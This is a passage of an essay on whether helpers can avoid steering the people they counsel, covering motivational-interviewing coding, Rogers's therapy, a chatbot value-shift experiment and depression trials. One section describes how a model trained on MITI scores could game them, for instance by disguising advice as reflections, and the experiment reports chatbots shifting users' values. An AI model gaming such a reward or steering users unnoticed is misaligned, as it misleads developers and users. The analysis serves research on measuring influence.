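- Cultivating Change Talk: how actively the counselor encourages the client's arguments for changing.
- Softening Sustain Talk: how far the counselor avoids dwelling on the arguments for staying the same.
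- Partnership: how far the counselor shares power and treats the client as the expert on change.
- Empathy: how well the counselor grasps the client's perspective, including what the client means but hasn't said.

The average of Cultivating Change Talk and Softening Sustain Talk is the technical score. The average of Partnership and Empathy is the relational score.

The coder also counts ten behaviors. Five of them are giving information, asking a question, affirming the client's strengths, seeking collaboration and emphasizing the client's autonomy. Two more are simple reflections, which add little to what the client said, and complex reflections, which add substantial meaning or emphasis. Advice counts as Persuade with Permission if the client asked for it, the counselor asked first, or the counselor added something like "it's up to you". Otherwise it counts as Persuade. The tenth behavior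 is Confront. Only Persuade and Confront count as contrary to MI. The coder records at most one question and one reflection per reply, even if the counselor uses several.

Two formulas turn these counts into scores:

- Reflection-to-question ratio = all reflections ÷ all questions
- Share of complex reflections = complex reflections ÷ (simple + complex reflections)

| Score | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|
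| Relational | 3.5 | 4 |
| Technical | 3 | 4 |
| Complex reflections | 40% | 50% |
| Reflections per question | 1 | 2 |

Moyers and colleagues set no threshold for persuading or confronting because they had no data to base one on. They describe the thresholds in the table as expert opinion. According to *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a 2026 article on MI for veterinarians, those thresholds still rest more on consensus than on research.

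Coders agree reasonably well on most of these measures. *Assessing the Integrity of Motivational Interviewing Interventions* (Moyers, Martin and colleagues, 2003) tested the MISC on 86 recordings from a program to help people quit smoking. Agreement was good to excellent for 75 percent of the global ratings but only 44 percent of the behavior counts. In 2016, Moyers and other colleagues tested the fourth version of the MITI by having four undergraduates code 50 recorded sessions. Agreement was mostly good to excellent, with Persuade with Permission the main exception. This exception matters for measuring steering because the code depends on whether the client agreed to hear the advice.

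Even when two coders agree on a measure, it can miss differences between clinicians. *Assessing treatment fidelity and contamination in a cluster randomised controlled trial* describes a diabetes trial in which clinicians trained in motivational interviewing and cognitive behavioral skills averaged 4.2 for empathy, while a comparison group averaged 3.4. Their reflection-to-question ratios were nearly the same, with medians of 0.44 for the trained clinicians and 0.50 for the others. The ratio alone would have suggested that the training had no effect.

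### A coded exchange

Suppose a woman is talking to a helper about her drinking, and the change goal is drinking less. They take five turns each.

| | Her remark | The helper's reply | MITI codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I've been drinking most nights since the divorce. Wine, mainly." | "Since the divorce, wine has become part of most evenings." | Simple reflection |
| 2 | "It's the only time I stop going over everything. I'm useless in the mornings, though." | "You're getting tired of losing your mornings." | Complex reflection |
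| 3 | "I suppose. My sister called last night and we fought about Mom's house again." | "How are those mornings affecting your work?" | Question |
| 4 | "I've been late twice this month. Nobody has said anything yet." | "You're worried somebody will. You could try not keeping wine in the house during the week." | Complex reflection; Persuade |
| 5 | "Maybe. I don't know what I'd do with myself all evening." | "The evenings would be long without it. What did you enjoy before?" | Simple reflection; Question |

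The first half of reply 5 could be coded as a complex reflection, but coders in doubt choose the simple code. The helper made four reflections and asked two questions, a ratio of 2. Two of the four reflections, or 50 percent, were complex. Both scores just reach "good". One of the helper's five turns (20 percent) contained advice she hadn't asked for, and the helper spoke 52 of the 113 words (46 percent). These last two figures are easy to compute but aren't official MITI scores. An exchange this short is only an illustration. For sessions of two to five minutes, Moyers and colleagues suggest using the behavior counts alone.

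A strict person-centered researcher would check whether the client had supplied both the topic and the point of each reply. Reply 1 passes. Just before reply 2, the client had given a reason to drink and a reason to stop. The helper chose the reason to stop and added that the client was tired of it, which she hadn't said. Reply 3 is worse because the client had brought up a fight with her sister, and the helper went back to the mornings and from there to her job. The advice in reply 4 fails, but the guess before it, that she is worried, might pass if the helper was ready to drop it. The reflection in reply 5 follows the client, but in the question after it, the helper assumes that she needs something to replace the wine.

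Under the MITI, one turn in five contains something contrary to MI, while under the strict coding, four in five contain some steering. If the researcher also stops counting reply 2 as a reflection, the ratio of reflections to questions falls from 2 to 1.5, which is "fair", and the share of complex reflections falls from 50 to 33 percent, which is below "fair". The researcher might not want a high share anyway, since counselors can use complex reflections to take a conversation in a new direction.

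Some replies that count in a counselor's favor under the MITI would count against a counselor under other strict codings. *Effects on clients of a reflective and a leading type of psychotherapy* classed approval, encouragement and giving information as leading responses, along with interpretation and advice. Telling the woman that she works hard to be a good parent would be an affirmation under the MITI but a leading response in that experiment.

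The two standards can also lead to opposite judgments. Suppose the helper had answered the remark about her sister with "Another fight about the house." A person-centered researcher would approve, and a MITI coder would record a simple reflection. But if the helper replied this way all session, the coder would have to rate Cultivating Change Talk very low. If that rating were 1 and Softening Sustain Talk were rated 4, the technical score would be 2.5, which is below "fair".

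Moyers and colleagues include nondirective listening among the reasons for a low rating, but add that such a session may still be highly empathic and clinically appropriate. They warn that the MITI is of limited value when the clinician doesn't want to influence the client. They also exclude goals such as "making a decision", which rules out the client who keeps thinking she should quit her job. With a goal like that, change talk would be about the need to decide rather than about either side of the dilemma, and nobody had tested how reliably coders could score it. For nondirective counseling they recommend the Partnership and Empathy ratings and some of the behavior counts, but the counts did not flag replies 2 and 3.

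### What the counts leave out

The most obvious thing coding misses is the helper's intention. The helper in reply 2 may have honestly guessed that she was tired of her mornings, or may have wanted her to hear herself agree that she was, and the wording would be the same. A coder therefore cannot observe Brodley's and Witty's distinction between checking an understanding and producing an effect. Researchers who care about this distinction ask the people involved. Ross measured counselors' intentions and clients' reactions separately, alongside Hill's categories. Even then, a counselor may not know, or may not admit, why a particular reflection came to mind.

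Selective emphasis is easier to detect, but only if someone codes the client's words too. Suppose a client makes ten remarks in favor of changing and ten against, and the helper reflects eight of those in favor and three of those against. All eleven reflections could be accurate, but the helper is steering by reflecting 80 percent of one side and 30 percent of the other. A coder who counts only the helper's reflections will miss this difference. The Softening Sustain Talk and Cultivating Change Talk scales measure some of the imbalance, but a higher score counts as a merit because an MI counselor is supposed to produce it.

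None of these numbers measures the effect on the client either. Her "I suppose" after reply 2 could be agreement or a polite way to drop the topic before she brought up her sister. A client may feel pushed by a question and hardly notice a suggestion. The numbers also don't show whether she will drink less next month, or whether she would have wanted the helper to try to bring that about.

### From measure to training reward

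Researchers can tolerate these gaps when comparing groups of counselors. If coders miss some steering in every session, they may still rank the groups correctly, and most counselors in a trial aren't looking for sentences that happen to score well. But reinforcement learning, over many thousands of attempts, favors whatever scores well, whether or not the designers of the score intended to reward it.

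Much of the MITI's scoring would be easy to exploit. If the reward were the reflection-to-question ratio, a model could raise it by never asking questions. It could also phrase advice as a reflection, such as "You're wondering whether it would help not to keep wine in the house." A coder would probably score that as a complex reflection, which would also raise the share of reflections that are complex. Asking several questions in one reply would lower the ratio no more than asking one. Adding "but it's your choice" to advice would keep it from counting against the counselor.

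The rules for doubtful cases would make the problem worse. When coders can't decide between Persuade and Giving Information, Moyers and colleagues tell them to choose Giving Information. Telling a patient that cardiac rehab is the best choice for most people in their situation counts as information, but saying it is the best choice "for you" counts as persuasion. In a clinical trial, this rule leads coders to slightly undercount persuasion. A model trained on the same rule could learn to phrase all its advice as what is best for most people.

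Human coders have some defenses, such as lowering the Partnership rating when a counselor asks permission perfunctorily or before every comment. A program that computed the reward from the counts alone couldn't do that, and a reward model trained to imitate the global ratings would make its own mistakes. Developers can add corrections as they find problems. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026) ranked models by their MITI scores but subtracted points for wordiness. If a developer made that penalty strong enough, it would favor a model that barely spoke.

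Something similar happened with human counselors. Rogers recalled that his group had learned a great deal from studying therapists' responses in minute detail, but that this attention "had consequences which appalled me." Within a few years, people knew the approach as a technique of reflecting feelings or, more crudely, of repeating the client's last words. Those counselors had at least met their clients and could notice when one got annoyed.

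A developer could still use the counts to monitor training, as long as they weren't also the reward. If a model's reflection-to-question ratio doubled while people reading its conversations saw no less steering, the developer would know to stop relying on the ratio.

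## Can a helper respond without influencing the person?

A counselor can avoid every reply that a coder would mark as directive and still change what a client talks about, for instance by sounding warmer at some moments than at others. Charles Truax, who had worked with Rogers, looked for this effect in recordings of Rogers's therapy sessions and published the results in 1966 as *Reinforcement and nonreinforcement in Rogerian psychotherapy*.

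### Warmth as a reward

Behavioral psychologists call it reinforcement when a reward makes the behavior it follows more frequent. The reward can be small. Joel Greenspoon reported in 1955 that students saying whatever words came to mind said more plural nouns if the experimenter murmured "mm-hmm" after each plural noun. A therapist's warmth could work the same way, but only if the therapist shows more of it after some remarks than after others. In Rogers's theory, the therapist's regard is unconditional, so it shouldn't depend on what the client has just said.

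Truax took 40 excerpts from a single successful case of Rogers's, which lasted 85 sessions. Each excerpt contained a statement by Rogers, the client's response, and Rogers's next statement. Clinical psychologists rated how much empathy, warmth and directiveness Rogers showed, and how much the client showed each of nine kinds of behavior. Truax counted empathy and warmth as rewards and directiveness as the opposite.

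Rogers's replies varied with five of the nine:

- insight
- learning to make finer distinctions about oneself and one's feelings
- concentrating on problems
- speaking clearly rather than ambiguously
- speaking in a style like Rogers's own

When the client sounded like Rogers, for example, Rogers was warmer, more empathic and less directive. His replies did not vary reliably with the client's anxiety, blocking (getting stuck) or catharsis (releasing strong feeling), or with whether the client's feelings were positive or negative.

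If warmth was acting as a reward, the five client behaviors that Rogers responded to selectively should have changed over the course of therapy, and the four he responded to evenly should have stayed the same. Truax's predictions were right for seven of the nine. Four of the first five changed in the expected direction, and three of the other four did not change.

This is fairly good evidence that Rogers responded unevenly to this client, but much weaker evidence that his unevenness changed the client. Insight tends to grow in successful therapy whatever the therapist rewards, and anyone who spends 85 sessions with another person may come to talk like them. It is also easier to be empathic toward someone whose remarks are clear, so the client may have been influencing Rogers. Several of the nine behaviors overlap, so seven correct predictions are less impressive than they look. To separate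 these explanations, a researcher would have to randomize when the therapist was warm, and few therapists would agree to that.

In Rogers's favor, he seems to have responded to resentment and fear as warmly as to pleasant feelings, which is what unconditional regard most obviously requires. But he apparently favored the way of talking that his therapy was supposed to produce.

### What a reflection leaves out

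Conversation analysts, who study recorded talk line by line, use the word "formulation" for a reply that puts into words what the other person has been saying. *What to take up from the patient's talk?*, an article on psychiatric interviews, likens formulations to Rogers's reflection. In *Formulations in first encounters*, Hak and de Boer (1996) write that the speaker of a formulation preserves part of what the other person said, deletes part and transforms part.

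*Diagnostic formulations in psychotherapy* (Antaki, Barnes and Leudar, 2005) includes an exchange in which a client says he wants more freedom. The therapist asks what for, and he lists sailing, walking and meeting people, "simple stuff really". The therapist sums this up as a wish to spend his days on things he loves, once he has sorted out his life. After half a second, the client quietly says yes. The summary keeps his pleasures in general terms, but it omits the word *freedom* and the people he wanted to meet, and it adds the idea that his life needs sorting out first.

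The deletions can be larger. Another client recorded by Antaki and colleagues describes her trouble sleeping and says a nurse told her not to take her pills after six o'clock because they were slightly stimulating, but her doctor told her they weren't. The therapist, who is drawing up a list of problems, suggests writing down "no bedtime routine" and "sleep" as separate problems, and leaves out the disagreement between the nurse and the doctor.

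Neither therapist was trying to be nondirective, and a careful follower of Rogers would have stayed closer to the client's words. But any reply shorter than the client's story has to leave something out. The usual defense is that the client can correct the reply, as Gloria corrected Rogers. *Reformulating and Mirroring in Psychotherapy* (Knol, Huiskes and colleagues, 2020) quotes another client who told his therapist that he wasn't "cutting himself off" from people but distancing himself from the stupidity of some of them.

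Still, a client's yes is weak evidence that the therapist got it right. Hak and de Boer note that people overwhelmingly confirm formulations, partly because rejecting one can imply that the other person wasn't listening properly. In one of their examples, the winner of a slimming contest tells a radio interviewer that she once felt life had nothing to offer and almost jumped in a river. The interviewer says she was ready to kill herself "because you were a big fatty." She says yes, then repeats her own reason, that she had nothing to look forward to. If people will accept a summary that crude, they will probably accept a small change of emphasis without noticing it.

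Knol and colleagues collected 200 excerpts in which therapists reflected back something their patients had said, drawn from eight patients in a Belgian trial of depression treatments. The therapist recast the patient's words in 147 excerpts and repeated some of them in 45. In one recast, a woman says that her mother used to pick up spiders easily, while she herself hits them with a slipper. After ten seconds of silence, the therapist says, "Tough lady." The woman agrees, softens it to "a bit of a tough lady", then says that she is calling her own mother a tough lady and that she is trying to understand her. Within a few lines, she treats the therapist's description as her own and begins to make up for having said it.

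A therapist who repeats a patient's exact words adds nothing to them, but still chooses which words to repeat. Another patient says she has started to feel pity for the child she used to be. The therapist waits 14 seconds and then says only, "Pity." Knol and colleagues describe such repetition as an indirect request to say more about the chosen word. Here it had no visible effect, because the patient was already talking about her mother.

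A helper who says less still influences the person. *On active listening in person-centred, solution-focused psychotherapy* (Leudar and Fitzgerald, 2010) traces both the good and the bad features of a therapist's listening style to the use of continuers, small sounds such as "mm-hm" that invite a speaker to go on. A listener who withholds continuers also helps select what the speaker goes on to discuss. In a medical interview that Hak and de Boer reprint, a woman says that all she remembers of her childhood ulcers is that her doctor was shocked to find two in a girl of her age. The physician doesn't respond to this remark and asks how the ulcers showed themselves.

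Most of this evidence comes from cognitive-behavioral, psychodynamic and medical conversations. Only two of the 18 studies that Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) review in *Emotion Talk in Psychotherapy* include client-centered therapy. The transcripts also can't show what a client would have said after a different reply. For example, the woman with the spiders might have called her mother tough a minute later without any prompting.

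### Chatbots told not to recommend

An experiment can show whether helpers influence people, at least on average. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes one with chatbots as the helpers. The researchers recruited 200 US adults and assigned 50 each to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and a comparison group.

In each of three rounds, participants read a real dilemma posted online, wrote at least 30 words of advice to the poster, and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values. One dilemma was about a better-paid job in another city and a partner who liked their current city. In another, an 18-year-old wanted to be a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. In the third, a 23-year-old had agreed to rent a place two hours from his family, who relied on him for money and to care for a younger sibling.

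Participants encountered AI only in the second round. Before writing their advice, people in the three chatbot groups exchanged at least five messages with the model, unless they reached a ten-minute limit first. The researchers instructed the model to act as a thinking partner, "never telling them what to recommend and never settling it for them", and named no values in the instructions. Each conversation opened with the same scripted question about what was worth weighing, so that participants wouldn't reveal a leaning for the model to agree with. The comparison group also read AI text but couldn't reply to it. They read a fixed passage of about 350 words, compiled by the researchers from the same three models' output, that restated considerations already in the dilemma.

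The questionnaire covered four groups of values. Openness to change and self-enhancement, which includes achievement and power, count as personal. Conservation, which includes security and tradition, and self-transcendence, which includes care for others, count as social. Rahman and colleagues first subtracted each person's average rating, so that someone who rated everything highly wouldn't appear to care more about everything. They then calculated:

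- Personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) ÷ 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) ÷ 2
- Effect of conversation = change in a chatbot group − change in the comparison group

All four groups began slightly on the social side. After the conversations, personal focus had risen by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, relative to the comparison group, on a questionnaire with ratings from 1 to 6. Divided by the spread of starting scores, the effects were d = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37. If the scores followed a bell curve, these shifts would move someone from the middle of the group to between the 64th and 70th percentile. The rise came mainly from self-enhancement, and participants' raw ratings for caring about others hardly fell.

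On the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the differences from the comparison group had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error was about a quarter of a point either way, so the study could have missed a small lasting shift. Even a temporary shift can matter, because people often consult an assistant just before they decide.

Participants rated the quality of the replies, how likeable and intelligent the model seemed, and how much they trusted it, among other things, but these ratings did not reliably predict who had shifted. Asking users whether an assistant had been fair and helpful would therefore not have revealed the shift.

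The conversations also influenced participants individually. People's advice shared more words and ideas with their own chatbot's messages than with messages the same model had sent another participant about the same dilemma. Yet the advice did not become more alike from person to person. Participants moved in the same direction on average, but each picked up different words and ideas.

The cause of the common direction is less clear. Rahman and colleagues suspect the individualistic Western values that other researchers have found in commercial models. But the conversation groups also spent about four minutes longer than the comparison group actively working on the problem in the second round. No group discussed the dilemma with another person or wrote private notes for the same length of time, so several minutes of effortful thinking may make people care more about achievement, whoever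 or whatever they are talking to. The researchers measured how closely the chatbots' messages resembled the advice, but this doesn't establish whether the chatbots gave more space to ambition than to loyalty.

The effect of the shift is also unclear. Rahman and colleagues did not score which way the advice went, so they can't say whether anyone who recommended the job would otherwise have recommended the partner. Participants were also considering other people's dilemmas. Someone weighing her own move might talk to the chatbot for longer and tell it more, as the researchers point out, but she might also start with firmer views.

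Two other experiments that Rahman and colleagues describe leave the question open. Yue Teng and colleagues (2026) found that five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgments changed them for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. But the neutral chats were about an unrelated topic, so they don't test a chatbot that discusses the decision itself. Anthony Wise and colleagues (2025) found that a model told to stay neutral could still shift people's preferences in a short exchange.

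### Intending to steer and having an effect

Person-centered therapists can accept most of this evidence, because few of them ever claimed to have no effect on their clients. Rogers wanted his clients to change. In *Empathic*, he calls empathy one of the most "delicate and powerful" ways therapists can use themselves, and he values it partly for changing personality and behavior. *What to take up from the patient's talk?* quotes his claim that self-exploration or insight follows a reflection of feeling "more often than would be expected by chance". Brodley assumed that different person-centered therapies probably have different effects on clients' lives.

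Grant and Brodley deny that the therapist is trying to bring about a particular effect. For them, directiveness lies in the therapist's aim. A host who serves dinner at seven affects when the guests go home, but isn't trying to make them leave. Similarly, a therapist who repeats the word *pity* because it seemed to be what the client meant may turn the conversation toward pity without intending to.

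This reply works well for a single reflection, but less well for a habit that the therapist knows about, because people are responsible for some of the effects they foresee as well as the ones they want. Suppose Rogers had read Truax's results halfway through a case. He would then have known that he grew warmer when the client talked like him, and that this might be teaching the client to do so. He still wouldn't have intended it, but most people would expect him to watch for the habit and try to correct it, just as they would expect a surgeon to change her manner if she learned that it made patients agree to operations.

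The reply is even weaker for an assistant that millions of people use. Therapists have leanings too, but one may be quick to notice reasons to leave a marriage and another reasons to stay, so across a city their influences partly cancel out. An assistant has much the same leanings with everyone. If a million people ask it about a choice between a better job and a partner's wishes, and talking to it tips one in a hundred toward the job, ten thousand more people take the job. None of them has reason to suspect that the assistant influenced them.

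A developer can also test whether its assistant steers users in a particular direction. Rogers could not test this in his own work, because he would have needed to randomly assign hundreds of comparable clients to different therapists. A company with that many users can run such a comparison in a few days. If it finds that the assistant does steer users and leaves it unchanged, the company can still truthfully say that it never meant to steer anyone, but this will no longer be much of a defense.

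Intention still matters for judging the company. A developer that finds its assistant favors ambition and tries to correct it has behaved better than one that added that preference to please an advertiser, even if both assistants have so far influenced their users equally. But for the user deciding about the job, the size of that influence is what matters.

### Three meanings and their tests

"Not influencing" someone can therefore mean at least three things:

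- No influence: the person thinks and decides exactly as they would have without the helper.
- No intended influence: the helper isn't trying to bring about any particular conclusion or decision.
- No systematic influence in one direction: the helper may affect people, but on average the effects don't favor one side.

The effect of the conversation on a person, *e*, is the person's score after talking to the helper minus the score the same person would have had without the conversation. If the helper has no influence, *e* is zero for everyone. If the helper has no systematic influence in one direction, only the average of *e* has to be zero, so one person might move a point toward career and another a point toward family. If the helper merely intends to have no influence, *e* can take any value for each person.

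Nobody can measure *e* for a single person, because one person can't both have the conversation and not have it. Researchers can estimate the average by assigning people at random, as Rahman and colleagues did, and an average clearly different from zero would refute the claim of no influence. No experiment could confirm that claim, since opposite effects can cancel out and small ones can go undetected. The measured effect also depends on what the conversation is compared with. The experiment compared talking with reading, and the reading also had an effect, because people's advice resembled the passage they had read. Compared with taking a walk, the chatbots' effect might have looked larger or smaller. No influence would be a strange goal anyway, since people usually seek help hoping it will make some difference to their thinking.

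Researchers can ask therapists about their intentions, as Ross did. An auditor studying an AI assistant could read the developer's instructions and the criteria the developer uses to score replies in training. Those documents would show what the developer intended, but not whether the model itself has aims. In the value experiment, the written instructions ruled out recommendations, but the participants' priorities still changed.

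The easiest claim to test is that a helper does not systematically influence people in one direction, provided the testers specify the direction and how large a shift they would tolerate. Judging by the precision of the value experiment, researchers using the same design would need about 750 people in each group to rule out an average shift of more than a tenth of a point. That is 15 times as many as Rahman and colleagues had, which would be expensive for a university but easily affordable for a large AI company. The result would cover only the values tested, so an assistant that treated career and family evenly could still steer people toward caution or toward seeing a therapist.

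An average can also hide a different kind of influence. Suppose an assistant endorsed whatever each user already leaned toward. People inclined to quit their jobs would become surer about quitting, and people inclined to stay would become surer about staying. If the groups were equal in size, the average would not move, and the assistant would pass the test even though it had influenced every user. To catch this, testers would have to record which way people leaned before the conversation and analyze the two groups separately.

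## Do clients do better when the therapist follows?

If steering obstructs growth, as Rogers believed, clients should improve more when their therapists follow than when their therapists lead. Researchers have tested this mainly on adults with depression. Clients in nondirective therapy improve, but no more than clients in more directive therapies, and in some comparisons slightly less. The importance of that small difference depends partly on what the "nondirective" therapists in the trials were doing.

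### Nondirective therapy for depression

The best evidence comes from randomized trials, which assign patients to therapies by chance. This tends to spread other differences evenly between the groups, so if one group ends up less depressed, the therapy is probably the cause. A meta-analysis puts the results of many trials on a common scale and then combines them. The scale used here, g, works much like the d in the experiment on chatbots and values. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

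Pim Cuijpers, Driessen, Hollon and colleagues (2012) published the first meta-analysis of nondirective supportive therapy for depressed adults. Patients in this therapy did clearly better than control groups (g = 0.58) but slightly worse than patients in other psychotherapies (g = −0.20). The difference from other psychotherapies disappeared when the researchers adjusted for allegiance, meaning an investigator's belief that one of the therapies is better. Only 8 of the 31 trials met all four quality criteria, according to National Elf Service's summary for clinicians, *Non-directive supportive therapy is effective for adult depression, according to new meta-analysis*.

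A newer meta-analysis, *Non-directive supportive therapy for depression* (2024), covers 48 trials and 5,075 participants and finds much the same. Nondirective therapy beat control groups by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average patient in it ended up less depressed than about 70 percent of the control patients. It trailed other therapies by 0.21, but in many of these trials the researchers had included it only as a control for the therapy they were studying. In the 14 comparisons where it wasn't a control, it trailed by only 0.05, with a margin of error from 0.17 behind to 0.07 ahead.

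Two other reviews cover the wider family of humanistic-experiential therapies, which includes person-centered and emotion-focused therapy. *Research on humanistic-experiential psychotherapies* (Elliott, Watson and colleagues, 2021) combined 91 studies, not all of them randomized, of many kinds of problems. *The efficacy of individual humanistic-experiential therapies for the treatment of depression* (Duffy, Simmonds-Buckley and colleagues, 2023) included only randomized trials of individual therapy, 17 in total. Both compared these therapies with other treatments, including cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), in which a therapist teaches clients to test gloomy thoughts and change the habits that keep them depressed.

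| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Difference (minus = the other therapy did better) |
|---|---|---|
| *Non-directive supportive therapy for depression* | Nondirective therapy and all other therapies | −0.21 |
| Same | Only where nondirective therapy wasn't the control | −0.05 |
| Elliott and colleagues, 2021 | Humanistic-experiential and all other therapies | −0.08 |
| Same | Humanistic-experiential therapies and CBT | −0.26 |
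| Duffy and colleagues | Humanistic-experiential and other therapies, end of treatment | −0.09 |
| Same | At follow-up, leaving out a comparison of two humanistic therapies | −0.21 |

None of these numbers is large, and none shows better results for therapists who follow. If steering held clients back, as Rogers claimed, the numbers would be above zero. Most of the table is consistent with the weaker claim that following does no harm.

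### Why a control group is a weak test

Researchers testing a new therapy need to know whether its techniques add anything to an hour a week with a sympathetic person, so they give a comparison group that time without the techniques. They often call this supportive or nondirective therapy. *Evaluating a brief imagery-based intervention for adolescent depression*, for example, describes a planned trial in secondary schools. One group of pupils gets a therapy based on mental imagery, and the other gets "non-directive support" for the same number of sessions. Research assistants with a background in psychological therapy deliver most of the sessions in both groups. The support is meant to control for the passage of time, talking to an empathic therapist, and everything else except the therapy's active components.

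Rogers thought the empathic therapist was the active component. Person-centered therapists train for years to provide what this design treats as background, and they don't usually also deliver a rival treatment that the project exists to promote. The support in the school trial also includes problem solving and keeping track of the pupil's symptoms and school attendance, so the adult has already chosen some of the topics. A poor result for this kind of support would be weak evidence about Rogers's therapy. The 2024 meta-analysis suggests that some researchers may have designed nondirective therapy as an "intent-to-fail" treatment.

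Some evidence suggests that such designs distort the results, but it is inconsistent. Duffy and colleagues found that researcher allegiance accounted for about 40 percent of the variation between trials, with each side's preferred therapy tending to do better. Humanistic therapies trailed by 0.23 when they served as controls and by 0.03 when they didn't, but with only 12 trials that difference could easily be chance. Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*, expected to confirm the pattern in 50 studies that a German scientific board had collected. Most of the investigators did lean against the humanistic therapy, and only about half of the humanistic treatments met a fairly lenient definition of a genuine therapy. Yet neither allegiance nor treatment quality reliably predicted how patients'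 symptoms compared at the end of treatment. At follow-up, allegiance did seem to matter. Humanistic therapy trailed by about 0.37 where investigators leaned against it and by about 0.16 elsewhere. That result was barely statistically significant, and Schünemann and colleagues tested a great many possible explanations.

Leaving out the weak versions causes a different problem, because they may be what patients get. *Do all psychological treatments really work the same in posttraumatic stress disorder?* criticizes an earlier meta-analysis for excluding most trials of supportive therapy, even though British primary care offered it more often than any other treatment to people with post-traumatic stress. Someone deciding what a national health service should pay for needs to know how ordinary supportive counseling performs, but testing whether Rogers was right requires trials in which the person-centered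 therapists were well trained and wanted to succeed.

### The Sheffield trial

The one large trial of that kind is *Clinical and cost-effectiveness of person-centred experiential therapy vs. cognitive behavioural therapy* (Barkham, Saxon and colleagues, 2021). It recruited 510 adults with moderate or severe depression from the public talking-therapy service in Sheffield, England, and randomly assigned 254 to person-centered experiential therapy and 256 to CBT, for up to 20 sessions. To take part, the 18 counselors had to pass an assessment of four recorded sessions. Any allegiance effect probably favored the counselors, since the research foundation of their professional association, the BACP, paid for the trial.

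Barkham and colleagues tested whether the person-centered therapy was "non-inferior", meaning at most slightly worse. They measured depression with a nine-question form scored from 0 to 27. They set the limit for "slightly worse" at 2 points because clinical staff told them smaller differences don't matter in practice. The therapy would count as non-inferior only if the whole margin of error for the difference in scores stayed within that limit.

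Person-centered therapy passed six months after assignment. Its patients averaged 12.7 points, compared with 13.3 in CBT. Adjusted for how depressed patients were at the start, the gap was 0.35 points in favor of person-centered therapy, with a margin of error from 1.53 better to 0.84 worse. At twelve months, when the researchers had scores from only 319 of the 510 patients, CBT was ahead by 1.73 points, with a margin of error from 0.26 to 3.19. CBT therefore probably did better over the year, but it's unclear from the trial whether the difference was large enough to matter. The advantage was clearest among severely depressed patients who had attended at least four sessions. *Person-centred experiential therapy versus cognitive behavioural therapy* (2021) concludes in its abstract that person-centered therapy "might be inferior to CBT at 12 months."

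I would give the later result more weight than it gets in the abstract, despite the missing patients. Follow-up was timed from assignment, and patients then waited about three months on average for a first session, so at six months many had only recently finished or were still in therapy. Duffy and colleagues also found that the advantage of humanistic therapies over usual care fell from 0.41 to a doubtful 0.14 after treatment ended, and that other therapies then did better. This is only partly independent support, because the Sheffield trial is among the 17 studies they included. One possible reason for the later difference is that CBT patients go home with exercises they can repeat when their mood drops. The pattern fits poorly with Rogers's theory, because clients who had discovered their own capacities should have kept growing after therapy ended.

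The Sheffield counselors practiced a version of the therapy that borrowed process guiding from emotion-focused therapy, and they worked more actively with clients' emotions than a classical client-centered therapist would. Brodley would not have recognized it as her own therapy. Their sessions also averaged 39.4 out of 60 for how well they practiced the method, just under the pass mark of 40, while the CBT therapists scored comfortably above their own pass mark. The trial supports counselors who guide the process and leave the content to the client, at least in the short run, but it gives much less support to counselors who guide neither.

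Some evidence suggests that guiding helps. When Duffy and colleagues grouped the therapies by how much the therapist guides the process, those with an experiential component did better than the therapies they were compared with, by 0.11, while person-centered and brief supportive therapies did worse. The difference between the groups did not reach the researchers' threshold for significance. Two small trials in their collection directly compared client-centered therapy with a version that included emotion-focused exercises, the comparison Brodley asked for in 1990. Barkham and colleagues read these trials as some evidence that the exercises improve outcomes. But Leslie Greenberg, an investigator on both trials, helped invent the exercises, so allegiance could have biased these results too, this time against client-centered therapy.

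At twelve months, patients in the two Sheffield groups were almost equally satisfied with their treatment, averaging 24.2 in person-centered therapy and 23.9 in CBT on the same questionnaire. Satisfaction scores alone would have given no reason to prefer either therapy.

### More reflections, no better results

A therapy includes many things besides following the client. To find out which parts help, researchers count how often therapists do each one in sessions and check whether clients who got more of it did better. The result is a correlation, r, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly.

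Reflection, the behavior most closely identified with Rogers, has almost no correlation with how well clients do. In *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023) combined results from 43 groups of clients, 2,710 people in all. Clients whose therapists reflected more did no better in what they said next (r = −0.01), in how the session went (0.01) or in how they were doing after therapy (0.03). Complex reflections were no more effective than simple ones. The correlations were slightly higher for reflections of change talk (0.12) and summaries of several things the client had said (0.15), but either could be due to chance. Elliott has spent much of his career on therapies in this tradition, so the result was unwelcome, which makes it more credible. The correlations are biased slightly toward zero because the researchers entered a zero whenever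 a study reported only that a result was not significant.

Yet empathy as a whole does go with better outcomes. *Empathy*, an earlier meta-analysis by Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011), found a correlation of 0.31 between empathy and outcome across 59 groups and 3,599 clients, so differences in empathy account for about 9 percent of the differences in outcome. A later update found a correlation of 0.28. The correlation was 0.32 when clients rated the therapist's empathy, 0.25 when outside observers did, and 0.20 when therapists rated themselves. In a handful of studies, therapists' accuracy in predicting how clients would describe themselves barely correlated with outcome (0.08).

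Neither set of results establishes cause and effect. Therapists may reflect more with clients who are stuck, which could hide a real benefit of reflection. The results for empathy could instead overstate its benefit, because clients who are getting better may think more kindly of their therapists. Therapists may also find improving clients easier to understand, which was a possible explanation of Truax's findings about Rogers. The observers' ratings make it less likely that clients' kinder views explain the whole link, but they can't rule out that improving clients are easier to understand.

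The two findings could both be roughly right if what matters is whether a reflection comes at the right moment and the client accepts it. Elliott and colleagues print two excerpts from the therapy of a woman they call Paula. In the first, the therapist guesses at the self-criticism behind Paula's feelings of failure. Paula sighs heavily, stays silent for almost nine seconds, and says no. In the second, near the end of therapy, Paula says she has begun standing up for herself and worries about becoming too aggressive. The therapist sums this up as a search for a healthy balance, and Paula agrees while the therapist is still speaking. A coder would record both replies as reflections. The studies in the meta-analysis measured how many such replies therapists gave but not how well they gave them, and the researchers found no quantitative study of skillful and clumsy reflections.

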